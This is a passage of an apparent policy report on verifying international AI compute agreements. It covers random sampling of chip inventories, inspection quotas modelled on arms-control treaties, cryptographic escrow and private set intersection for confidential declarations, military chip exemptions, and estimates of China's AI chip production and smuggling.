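Inspectors also have to spread their sample across the hall. AI chips usually sit eight to a server, and someone who removes 1,000 chips would probably take 125 whole servers. Inspectors therefore need to open about 150 different servers, and they may as well read all eight chips in each. If they opened only 19 servers at random and read all 152 chips, they would have a 32% chance of picking at least one of the 125.

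### Why the number of sites drives the cost

Now suppose a state declares 400 sites and four of the declarations are false. The same formula gives 400 × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/4</sup>), so inspectors must visit 211 sites for a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the four. That is more than half of the sites, compared with 0.3% of the chips in the hall. The share is larger because d, the number of false entries, is much smaller. A large theft from a hall leaves hundreds of false entries, while a state can confine the same theft to a few sites, or to one.

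Visiting a site also costs far more than checking a serial number, because each visit needs flights, escorts, security clearance and several days of a team's time. The 95% chance of detection holds only if inspectors always notice when a site they visit is false. If their sample inside the building catches the problem 95% of the time, the overall chance of detection drops to about 94%.

With 18 visits a year, the chance of reaching one of the four false sites is only 17%. Eighteen is a realistic number because the United States and Russia allowed each other that many a year under New START. The quotas in their treaties were all about this size.

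| Treaty | Short-notice visits each side could make in a year | Permanent monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | 20 for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years | One missile factory gate in each country |
| START I (1991) | 15 to check declared numbers at bases, 10 to count warheads on missiles | Certain missile factories |
| New START (2010) | 18, of which at most 10 at bases with deployed weapons | None |

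According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, New START inspectors confirmed the number of warheads on deployed missiles, counted the nuclear weapons on bombers and checked that each side had converted or destroyed the weapons it had removed from its account. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived for 13 years beside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia that made a permitted missile closely resembling a banned one. They checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. A chip-packaging plant would be a natural place for a similar post.

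Eighteen visits were enough for New START because there were few places to visit. About 35 Russian sites were open to inspection, and if the declarations for four of them had been false, 18 random visits would have had a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the four. Satellites could also count the silos between visits. A state with 400 data centres would need a quota closer to the practice of the IAEA, which carries out 2,900 inspections a year at roughly 700 facilities, or about four visits each.

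To catch a loss within 90 days, inspectors would have to repeat the 211 visits every quarter, which makes 844 a year. At 18 visits a year, the chance of reaching one of the four false sites rises to about 60% after five years, but a violator would have finished training long before then.

### Fewer sites, or better-chosen ones

If the owners moved their chips from the 400 sites into 40, as a consolidation rule would require, 22 visits would give a 95% chance of reaching at least one of four false sites. The old quota of 18 would give 92%. A violator might respond by cheating at one site instead of four. Inspectors would then have to visit 38 of the 40 sites for a 95% chance of reaching it, and 18 visits would give a 45% chance, ten times the 4.5% chance with 400 sites.

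With 40 sites, inspectors could also stay permanently. Scher and colleagues choose continuous monitoring over random visits, and point out that governments already monitor many private facilities continuously. Keeping two inspectors on duty at a site around the clock takes about ten people, allowing for shifts and holidays. At that rate, 40 sites would need 400 people, and 400 sites would need 4,000, which is 14 times the number of IAEA inspectors in 2021.

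Where consolidation is politically impossible, inspectors can make fewer visits overall by concentrating on the sites that matter most. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already does this. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by risk and more often inspects the plants that make the riskier ones.

Suppose 40 of the 400 sites have 10,000 chips each and the other 360 have 300 each. The inspectors are looking for a loss of 3,700 chips, the significant quantity for a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If a state took all of them from one large site, 211 random visits would reach that site only 53% of the time. The inspectors could instead visit all 40 large sites and a random 75 of the small ones. To take 3,700 chips from small sites alone, the state would have to empty at least 13, and the 75 visits would reach at least one of those about 95% of the time. This plan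 takes 115 visits rather than 211 and gives a better chance of detecting the loss.

Inspectors who checked nine random chips at each of the 40 large sites would detect the loss more than 95% of the time, whether the state had taken 3,700 chips from one site or about 90 from each. They would check many more than nine, because reading another serial number takes almost no extra effort once they are on site.

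Risk-weighting fails if the state can predict which sites will not be inspected. Each small site in this example still has a 21% chance of a visit each year. If inspectors dropped the small sites, the state could collect its 3,700 chips from them with no risk of inspectors catching it there.

### A visit from notice to report

No one has carried out a chip inspection under a treaty, but Baker and Shavit describe most of the steps, and the rest can come from arms control. A visit to the hall with 50,000 chips could go as follows.

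1. The inspecting body gives notice. The less time the operator has, the harder it is to fill empty racks with chips from somewhere else. At declared nuclear sites, the Additional Protocol cut the notice from 24 hours to two. New START gave the host country at least 32 hours before a team landed, but the team did not name the site until it had arrived.
2. The operator stops all movement of chips, and inspectors watch the exits and search whatever leaves. Under New START the host had an hour to do this once it knew the site. The freeze prevents the operator from showing the same chips at two sites, or moving unlisted chips into a room that inspectors have already searched. If another data centre is within a few hours' drive, inspectors should freeze that one too.
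3. Inspectors draw 150 serial numbers at random from the site's declared list. If the operator chose the racks, it would choose good ones. The draw has to follow the freeze, or the operator could fetch the chosen chips from a secret site. Inspectors also pick some racks on the floor and look up their chips in the list. The draw from the list finds declared chips that are missing, and the check from the floor finds chips that nobody declared.
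4. A technician opens the racks while inspectors watch. This exposes empty servers with working lights on the front, which a count of racks from the corridor would miss.
5. Inspectors read each chip's serial number, both on the package and electronically. A chip that belongs to another site's list will give the wrong number even if someone has glued a new label on it. Owners who have secretly sold a chip cannot produce it at all.
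6. Inspectors test whether the chip is genuine and works. They power it up, run a short standard calculation and look for signs of tampering. The test catches dead boards with copied labels, and slower chips in the place of fast ones.
7. Before they leave, inspectors seal the storerooms and check the cameras, so that they can detect anyone who removes chips the next day.
8. They compare the results with the declaration. The operator may be able to explain a missing chip with a repair record or a shipping paper. Inspectors should also search the national list for serial numbers that appear twice, which would expose a state that had entered one chip at two sites.

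Serial numbers make the freeze on movement less critical than it was for missiles. If inspectors only counted chips, a state could move 1,000 of them from one hall to the next between inspections and pass both. If inspectors asked for particular serial numbers, the moved chips would not match unless the state could also forge their electronic identity.

Some of the tests in step 6 can be less thorough than others. Nuclear inspectors combine rough measurements of many containers with precise measurements of a few, and Lu and colleagues work out how large each sample should be. Chip inspectors can do the same. A state that removes 1,000 H100s and leaves dead boards in their place creates 1,000 false entries, so inspectors must power up all 150 sampled chips. A state that swaps H100s for chips 80% as fast must swap 5,000 to gain the same computing power, so careful speed tests of 30 chips would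 have a 95% chance of including a swapped one.

Inspectors must also allow for tests that miss some fakes. If a test detects only half of them, a sample of 150 chips gives a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%, and inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips to get back to 95%.

At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, a team of ten would need a little over three days to examine 150 chips. The disruption to the data centre would be modest. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day, because chips work in groups. On that assumption, the data centre would lose 15,000 chip-days, or 0.08% of the hall's annual total.

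If inspectors find one false chip in a sample of 150, they know that something is wrong but not how much, because the result is consistent with anywhere from about eight to about 1,800 false chips in the hall. They would need a much larger sample to tell whether the operator had mislaid a server or emptied a row.

### Seals, cameras and chips that identify themselves

A clean sample is evidence only about the chips in the hall on the day of the visit. The operator could remove chips a week later, so inspectors would need something like the IAEA's seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. In 2019 and 2020 the agency checked about 25,000 seals a year.

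Seals work for chips in storage, but technicians in a working data centre have to open servers for repairs. If 3% of the chips fail each year, a hall of 50,000 needs about four replacements a day. If every server were sealed, these repairs would soon break many of the seals, so a broken seal would not by itself indicate a violation.

Cameras are better for working halls, because chips can leave only through a few doors. They can show that nobody has carried out a server, but not that the chips inside it have been left alone. Scher and Thiergart also limit cameras to making sure that declared chips stay in their data centres. Cameras need no new technology. According to MIRI's *Summary*, inspectors could begin visits and install cameras almost immediately if governments granted access. Ansari also rates physical inspection as usable today, but warns that it takes a great deal of labour.

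The third aid would be a chip that can prove its identity. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the signature shows which chip replied. Inspectors could check every chip in a country remotely each day. The reply time also limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the request must have come from within 150 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could check locations this way for less than $1 million over several years.

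That distance is good enough to show that a chip has not left the country, but a chip in a secret building across town would pass. The method also fails if someone extracts the key, which MIRI thinks a well-resourced attacker could do with current chips. Ansari expects the software version in the near term and says versions with strong tamper protection still need research.

| Aid | Which visits it saves | How a state could defeat it | Readiness |
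|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | Recounts of stored chips | Forging a seal, or entering another way | In use for nuclear material |
| Cameras | Recounts of chips in working halls | Removing chips from inside a server, or faking the video | Usable almost at once |
| On-chip identity and location | Routine checks that chips exist and are in the country | Extracting the chip's key | Software near-term, strong protection years away |

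Physical inspection can partly make up for the weakness of on-chip checks. Shavit argues that most attacks on a chip's hardware leave damage that its owner would find nearly impossible to hide from an inspector. Inspectors could therefore check all the chips remotely and examine a few for damage. If an attacker had extracted the keys from 1,000 of the 50,000 chips in a hall, the same sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips.

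Shavit also suggests sending the sampled chips to a neutral site so that inspectors need not visit the data centre. But a state could take the requested chips out of a secret data centre and send them in, so receiving the right chip proves only that the state still has it. Reliable location checks would close this gap and let inspectors sample chips from all 400 sites without visiting each one. This would reduce the cost more than any other improvement, but location checks are the least mature of the three aids.

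### Sites that are not on the list

Random sampling covers only the sites that a state has declared, so inspectors cannot use it to find a warehouse missing from the list, however many sites they visit.

A treaty with a fixed quota of inspections should reserve some for suspected sites. If four of 400 declared sites have false declarations, a visit to a randomly chosen site has a 1% chance of reaching one. If tips about undeclared buildings prove right one time in five, following one up is 20 times as likely to uncover a violation.

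## Protecting commercial and military secrets in the declarations

The serial-number lists of all 400 sites in the last example would together describe a country's AI industry in far more detail than any company or ministry publishes. A government might refuse to hand them over even if it meant to comply with the agreement. Nuclear powers have the same reservations about declaring their warheads. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, observed that most states were reluctant to make any baseline declarations.

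### What an inventory gives away

Competitors could use the inventory to estimate a company's capacity and plans. If a developer lists 50,000 H100s on fast links in one building, its rivals know it can finish a 10<sup>25</sup>-operation run in less than a week. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice of every transfer, so rivals with access to the notices would also learn of expansions in advance.

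Declarations would expose chip suppliers' prices and costs. If a declaration shows that a supplier sold 100,000 chips to one customer, and the supplier's accounts show $3.1 billion from that customer, the price was $31,000 a chip, and the next buyer will ask for the same. The share of working dies, which inspectors need to estimate production, would let another manufacturer work out what each chip costs to make. Serial numbers alone can reveal output. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians used the numbers on captured German tanks to estimate that Germany had built 327 tanks in August 1942. German records later showed 342, while conventional intelligence had suggested about 1,550.

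Governments worry most about disclosing locations. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) explains that North Korea has resisted American demands for a full declaration of its nuclear sites because the United States would be left with a target list if talks collapsed. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which Iran had declared and the IAEA had inspected. The attackers did not need the declarations to find the plants, but a government deciding whether to list its data centres would probably remember the attacks.

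Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Checks on what chips compute can expose models and data. An inventory reveals less, but it covers every site.

### Who needs which facts

The inspecting body needs much more detail than the other parties do, at least in principle.

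| Information | Who could exploit it | What the inspecting body needs | What the other party needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at each site | Rival AI developers | The full list, or a way to sample it | The national total |
| Buyers of each chip | Rival suppliers | Enough to match sales with declarations | The number of unmatched chips |
| Share of dies that work | Rival manufacturers | The factory's test results | The number of chips made |
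| Site addresses | Armed forces, saboteurs | The address of each site it visits | Confirmation that suspected sites are on the list |

The last column is sufficient only if the other party trusts the inspecting body, and Scher and colleagues do not expect the United States and China to trust it. Their draft treaty requires its technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, but also to pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered, so that each can do its own analysis. The secrecy rules would therefore keep an American manufacturer's production data from outsiders, but not from the Chinese government, which supports the manufacturer's competitors.

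Alternatively, a central authority could keep the declarations private. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sketches a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" for such a body, modelled on the itemised lists that nuclear plants send to the IAEA. She thinks developers might be more willing to file it if it stayed unpublished, but rates the idea as hard to achieve for now because no such authority exists. Her report would also list processors, storage, network hardware and cooling systems. A ledger that only has to balance could leave out most of these details, so they could not leak from the declarations.

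### Ordinary protections

The IAEA's standard agreement requires the agency to protect "commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information" that it learns during inspections. With narrow exceptions, it may not share this information with other states. Its staff are bound to secrecy and, according to Scher and colleagues, face criminal penalties for leaks. A state can also ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, so the documents never leave the country. A chip factory could do the same with its test results, letting inspectors read them in a locked room and leave with only the number of finished chips.

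During visits, the Additional Protocol allows managed access, under which the host may restrict what inspectors see as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists measures such as covering equipment, removing papers, switching off screens and letting inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In a data centre, the operator could cover network diagrams and turn off monitors showing customers' jobs before inspectors read the serial numbers.

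Governments can also publish totals and keep the details private. START I included a classified agreement on exchanging the coordinates and diagrams of missile sites. Under New START, the two sides exchanged detailed data but published mainly totals. Russia's published totals for September 2022 were 540 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,549 warheads and 759 launchers.

Regional chip totals could reveal how many chips a single company has. If only two companies have data centres in a region with 100,000 chips, the one with 60,000 can work out that the other has 40,000. Statistical offices avoid this by withholding any figure that covers too few firms. Changes in a total can be just as revealing. If it rises by 50,000 in the quarter when one company opened a building, others can infer how many chips the building holds.

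All these protections depend on people keeping secrets, so they do not help when the inspectors work for the rival government. A central database of every chip's location would also be an obvious target for hackers.

### Locking the list

The escrow designed by Philippe and colleagues lets a state commit to a complete declaration while revealing only small parts at a time. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a small change in the text gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code.

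Suppose a state has only four chips. The codes here are invented and shortened, since a real one would have 64 characters.

| Record | Random value | Lock (the hash of both) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. H100, serial 5501, Hall A | 83f1 | c27e |
| 2. H100, serial 5502, Hall A | 0b9d | 41a8 |
| 3. Ascend 910C, serial 7310, Hall B | e64c | 9d05 |
| 4. H20, serial 2087, Hall C | 57a2 | f3b6 |

1. The state writes one record per chip, adds a fresh random value to each and computes the locks.
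2. It gives inspectors the four locks and keeps the records and random values. The inspectors now know that it claims four chips, but nothing about them.
3. The two sides choose a record together, so that neither can steer the choice. Each secretly picks a number, and both then reveal them. If the numbers are 5 and 10, the sum is 15, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so they open record 3.
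4. The state sends record 3 and its random value, e64c. The inspectors compute the hash themselves and get 9d05, which proves that the state has not altered the record since handing over the locks.
5. The inspectors go to Hall B and look for the chip with serial number 7310.

The random value is essential because serial numbers are easy to guess. If they have 13 digits, there are 10<sup>13</sup> possibilities, and a gaming card can compute more than 10 billion hashes a second. Without the random value, a rival could try every serial number in about 17 minutes and see which codes appeared on the list. A supplier could do it faster, since it knows which numbers it has used. With a random value of 256 bits, the rival would have to try about 10<sup>77</sup> values for each serial number it guessed. The state needs a different random value for each record, because otherwise inspectors who opened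 one record could use its value to guess the serial numbers in all the others.

The full set of locks for the earlier state with 2,655,000 chips would take up about 85 megabytes. Philippe and colleagues shorten such a set by hashing the locks in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one code remains. They write that North Korean diplomats could bring a declaration of their entire nuclear and missile programme to the table on a piece of paper. For chips under a national cap, the full set is probably better, because the other party can count the locks to see how many chips the state is claiming.

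A site's record could be locked in layers, so that opening the outer layer would reveal its address while the number of weapons there stayed hidden until shortly before the inspection. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) gives each field of a record its own random value, so a state can reveal where a warhead is without revealing who handled it. A chip record could likewise show the model and site but not the owner. Some facts would still leak. In one of Perry's examples, inspectors who open one entry in a warhead's history can work out parts of the previous entry, because the treaty's rules limit what could have changed in between.

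Inspectors can also check a locked list by random sampling. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose locking the data that enters and leaves a data centre. They calculate that opening 3,200 records at random would give a 96% chance of detecting false records if one record in a thousand is false. The same calculation applies to a list of chips, provided inspectors also inspect the 3,200 chips in person. For the state described earlier, they would open only 0.12% of the list.

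The method hides site addresses much less well. In the earlier example, inspectors had to visit 211 of 400 sites. If they drew a new random sample each quarter, they would know 53% of the addresses after the first round and about 95% after a year. Escrow therefore only delays disclosure of the target list. For North Korea, delay was the purpose, since each disclosure could follow a concession from the other side. A state that wanted to keep its data-centre addresses secret permanently would have to accept fewer inspections or rely on remote checks.

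Satellites can sometimes replace site visits. The UN disarmament research institute's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (UNIDIR, 2025) suggests that a state could prove it is limiting its missiles by letting satellites observe empty silos, chosen from a locked list using public random numbers. Satellites can't count the chips inside a building, so this method could at most show that a data centre had closed.

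### Matching two lists without showing them

A supplier's sales list would be the best check on a holder's declaration, but the supplier does not want to reveal its customers and the holder does not want to reveal what it bought elsewhere. Private set intersection lets them count the entries their lists share without exchanging the lists.

One version works because raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order. Both sides first convert each serial number into an ordinary number by the same public rule. Suppose a chip's number is 5, the supplier's secret power is 3 and the holder's is 7, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The supplier computes 5³ and sends the remainder, 10. The holder raises 10 to the 7th power and gets 14. If the holder has the same chip on its own list, it computes 5<sup>7</sup> and sends the remainder, 17. The supplier raises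 17 to the 3rd power and also gets 14, which shows that the chip is on both lists. A chip whose number is 6 would end up as 4. With numbers hundreds of digits long, neither side can work back to the other's entries.

If the holder shuffles the supplier's entries before returning them, the supplier learns only how many match. Suppose the supplier sold 300,000 chips to customers in a country and 285,000 match the country's declaration. Inspectors would then ask about the other 15,000, some of which may have been exported or scrapped.

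Either side could cheat by changing the list it enters. A supplier could add serial numbers of chips it never sold, to find out whether the holder had bought from a competitor. A holder could enter numbers for chips it does not have, though it would risk inspectors asking to see them. Both should therefore lock their lists beforehand and prove that they entered those same lists. Manufacturers could make it harder to guess competitors' serial numbers by giving each chip a long random identifier instead of a sequential number.

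Joint computation can produce totals in a similar way. For example, three suppliers might have sold 200,000, 70,000 and 30,000 chips. Each could split its figure into three random pieces that add up to it, keep one, and give one to each of the other two.

| Supplier | Piece kept or sent to A | Piece kept or sent to B | Piece kept or sent to C | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000 | −40,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
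| B | 10,000 | 80,000 | −20,000 | 70,000 |
| C | −50,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Subtotal announced | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |

Each supplier adds up the pieces of the sales figures it holds and announces only the subtotal. The subtotals add up to the correct total, although no supplier has seen another's sales. But if two of the three suppliers pool what they know, they can subtract their own sales from the total and learn the third's.

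Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre whose hardware both governments have checked. It could run such comparisons confidentially by taking both lists, reporting only the mismatches and erasing the rest. The computation would be simpler, but each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the machines.

### What has worked so far

Companies already use some of these methods on a large scale. Google's Chrome browser compares users' passwords with billions of leaked ones without Google learning the passwords. In 2008 about 1,200 Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet in an auction that computed the price from concealed bids. The cryptocurrency Zcash uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

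In arms control, these methods are still at the prototype stage. According to Perry, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed locked declarations for tanks and other conventional forces in Europe as early as 1990, but the treaty signed that year relied on ordinary data exchanges. In 2023, Perry's team showed the US State Department a prototype for tracking warheads. In that system, whenever a warhead moves or changes status, its owner sends a lock and a zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. Preparing each proof took about 37 minutes on one rented server, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. The earlier chip ledger had 1.1 million additions and removals in a year, so at that speed the state would need about 80 such servers running continuously, a trivial number for a country with millions of AI chips.

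The prototype ran on invented data and compared each entry only with the previous one for the same warhead. A chip ledger also needs rules that cover the whole list. If a state entered one chip at two sites, the two locks would look unrelated because their random values differ, so inspectors could not search for duplicates. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that no serial number occurs twice, but Perry did not test this kind of rule.

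A government might also suspect that a rival's standard hash function has a hidden weakness. Perry's prototype runs every record through an American and a Russian function and joins the results, so a forger would have to break both. The same approach could combine an American function with China's national standard.

### What a lock cannot prove

If a state locks a false record, the record will still be false when it is opened. Perry assumes that the warhead data are accurate because the United States and Russia use the same databases to run their own arsenals, where mistakes are dangerous. Cloud companies have a similar reason to keep accurate records of the chips they rent out. But a state can keep a separate file for chips in a secret warehouse, and its locked list will still pass every test.

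An escrow makes it harder to add a forgotten or hidden site later. Philippe and colleagues would divide North Korea into 151,200 map squares and lock an entry for each, even though they expect only 100 to 200 to contain sites. If the United States suspected a particular square, North Korea would have to open that entry. The inspection could wait if the entry listed a site, but if it was empty, North Korea would have to admit inspectors to show that nothing forbidden was there. With an ordinary declaration, a state could claim that it had been about to report the site, as Syria could when it kept amending its list of chemical weapons.

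Private matching adds evidence from a second source, so it can reveal that a state left imported chips out of its declaration. It cannot detect chips missing from both lists, such as those a state made in a factory it controls and never recorded as sold.

### Military chips

Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover that work too. Scher and colleagues expect some agencies to want no monitoring at all. But a government that wanted to break the agreement would probably use the same agencies, because they already have secure buildings and staff with clearances.

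The parties could leave military chips out of the account. Nuclear safeguards similarly let a state withdraw material from inspection for a military purpose other than weapons, such as submarine fuel. The state must tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of the material, and inspections resume when it returns to civilian use. Brazil and Australia, which plan to operate nuclear submarines, have been negotiating the first such arrangements.

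An exemption for military chips would be hard to keep small enough. A military with 40,000 exempt H100s could reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about eight days, so the exemption would defeat a limit at that level. The same chips would need more than two years to reach a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>, so the parties might accept the risk.

A separate ceiling on exempt military chips would at least stop that stock from growing unnoticed. Each state could have up to 40,000 and would not have to say where they were. Chips would leave the civilian account at an agreed handover point, where inspectors would record their serial numbers, and broken chips would come back the same way for destruction. If the civilian account balanced, inspectors could verify the ceiling without entering a military site. A government that wanted to keep its exact number secret could use a zero-knowledge proof to show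 that it was within the ceiling. But the ceiling would not limit what the chips computed, so if the agreement set a low training limit, the ceiling would have to be in the low thousands.

Inspectors could also check military sites under tighter restrictions. Under START and New START, they counted the warheads on missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. A military data centre could similarly disconnect its storage, cover its racks and show only the serial numbers of chips that inspectors selected. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, though they warn other states may see the special treatment as unfair.

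| Treatment of 40,000 military H100s | What the other party learns | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Nothing, or only a total | The stock grows, or the military trains a forbidden model |
| Separate ceiling | That the number is below the ceiling | The military trains a forbidden model |
| Restricted on-site checks | The location, the number of chips and some information about their use | The host conceals work behind the restrictions |

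Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible. If an army moved its routine computing, such as logistics and translation, to ordinary monitored data centres, it could keep a smaller secret stock, and a low ceiling would restrict it less. But no army would run its most secret work in a building open to inspectors from a rival state. The draft also requires both the United States and China to agree to an inspection of a suspected site, so either government could block a visit to its own bases.

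## Checking production when the United States and China see each other unequally

If the United States and China exchanged chip declarations, each would have to judge the other's production figures, but they would start with unequal knowledge. The companies that make the dies and memory for most American AI chips publish accounts and are subject to American or allied law. China increasingly makes its own chips, and its manufacturers disclose less. Huawei, its largest AI chip designer, does not say who makes its high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT, China's biggest maker of working memory (DRAM), listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026 and publishes quarterly results, but its prospectus lists no high-bandwidth memory project.

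| Subject | What outsiders can learn about China | What outsiders can learn about the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | Mostly anonymous reports about SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer | TSMC's revenue and Nvidia's quarterly sales |
| Memory | CXMT's total sales | The accounts of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, some company statements | Satellite images, building permits, company statements |
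| Chips held by the armed forces and intelligence agencies | Very little | Very little |

Outsiders can still estimate the computing capacity of some Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, mainly from satellite images and a model of how much cooling equipment the chips need.

Beijing has better sources but a much larger stock to check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 come to about 14.5 million and 2 million. A 1% undercount would miss 145,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 20,000 in China.

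Beijing would worry most about chips held for the US government. If a cloud company buys 40,000 chips and reserves them for an intelligence agency, Nvidia records the sale just as it would if the chips ran a chatbot. Beijing might be able to estimate how many chips the United States has, but it could not tell from published records how many the government uses in secret.

### How many chips China makes

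Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department's head of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000. On average, the Huawei chips sold by then had about 0.56 of an H100's speed, so the two figures differ by about 336,000 H100-equivalents. This gap equals 91 significant quantities under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

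Kessler did not publish his method. The two figures might be closer than they look if he left out chips assembled from foreign parts. Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024, and many of the dies in its best 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, reportedly came from TSMC. The chip's memory came from South Korea.

Epoch AI expects production of 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It gets this figure by adding up the memory available from each source and calculating how many chips that memory is enough for.

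| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign memory stockpiled before export controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make 121,000 H100-equivalents a year, about a seventh of Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Some much lower views of Huawei's output seem to depend on a similar assumption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That cannot be right if Epoch AI's total is correct, because a hundred times 880,000 would be close to what Epoch AI expects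 from Nvidia in 2028.

Other estimates start from wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. It calculated that SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else, so dies were not the limit. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese news report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, puts last year's Chinese capacity at only about 30,000 wafers a month. It also quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, blaming China's chip shortage on a lack of advanced manufacturing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* likewise points to SMIC, whose wafers yield substantially fewer good dies than TSMC's.

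The Wall Street Journal's sources also expect Huawei to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. This gives Epoch AI's figure only limited support, because half of that figure is the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that Huawei reportedly plans to make. A plan leaked by insiders could turn out too high, or Huawei could have leaked it on purpose.

Market shares are even less useful for an inventory. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*. Nobody can convert that share into a number of chips without knowing the size of the market. Rhodium Group also gives only ratios, but its scenarios show how much depends on Chinese factories. With strict enforcement of US controls, American computing power in 2030 would be 17 times China's if Chinese production grew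 slowly and 5 times if it grew fast.

### How many chips China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that there are about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China, counting Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled chips. Chips rented abroad would add about a million, but they belong in a separate account. The table compares the uncertainty in each part with the significant quantities for two training limits. The smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI, as does the estimate of Google's own TPUs, which is included for comparison.

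| Stock at the end of 2025 | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Width of the range in significant quantities, limit of 10<sup>25</sup> | The same, limit of 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 146 | 1.5 |
| Legally imported into China | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 47 | 0.5 |
| Smuggled into China | 660,000 | 290,000–1,600,000 | 354 | 3.5 |
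| Google's TPUs | Almost 4,000,000 | 3,100,000–4,500,000 | 378 | 3.8 |

Outsiders are more uncertain about one American company's chips than about everything Chinese companies have made. The US government would know more about Google's chips than Epoch AI does, but the Chinese government might not. Each side could therefore claim the other might be hiding hundreds of significant quantities under the lower limit.

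About 1.2 million of the Chinese-made chips come from nine companies other than Huawei, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon. By ChinaTalk's figures, the chips of all nine are on average below the American threshold of 4,800 TPP. A ledger with that threshold could leave out most of these chips, which together equal about 204,000 H100s, or 55 significant quantities under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>.

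Epoch AI's figures for Chinese-owned and smuggled chips add up to almost the same total, 1.78 million. But ChinaTalk took its figures for Huawei and for legal imports from Epoch AI, and both based their smuggling estimates partly on the same model from CNAS (2025), an American think tank. ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing power China's AI industry needs and got 2.8 million including rented chips, the same as its supply estimate, though it says the demand estimate involved more guesswork.

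A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure counts 16-bit operations, but only about 800,000 if it counts 8-bit operations. Inspectors would need to know which operations it counts and whether it includes smuggled chips.

### Chips that one side suspects and the other would have to admit

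Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts with chips that left legitimate suppliers according to indictments and news reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each seems to sell. The first method gives 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gives 700,000, with a combined estimate of 660,000. The first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, though nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught as often as tax evaders.

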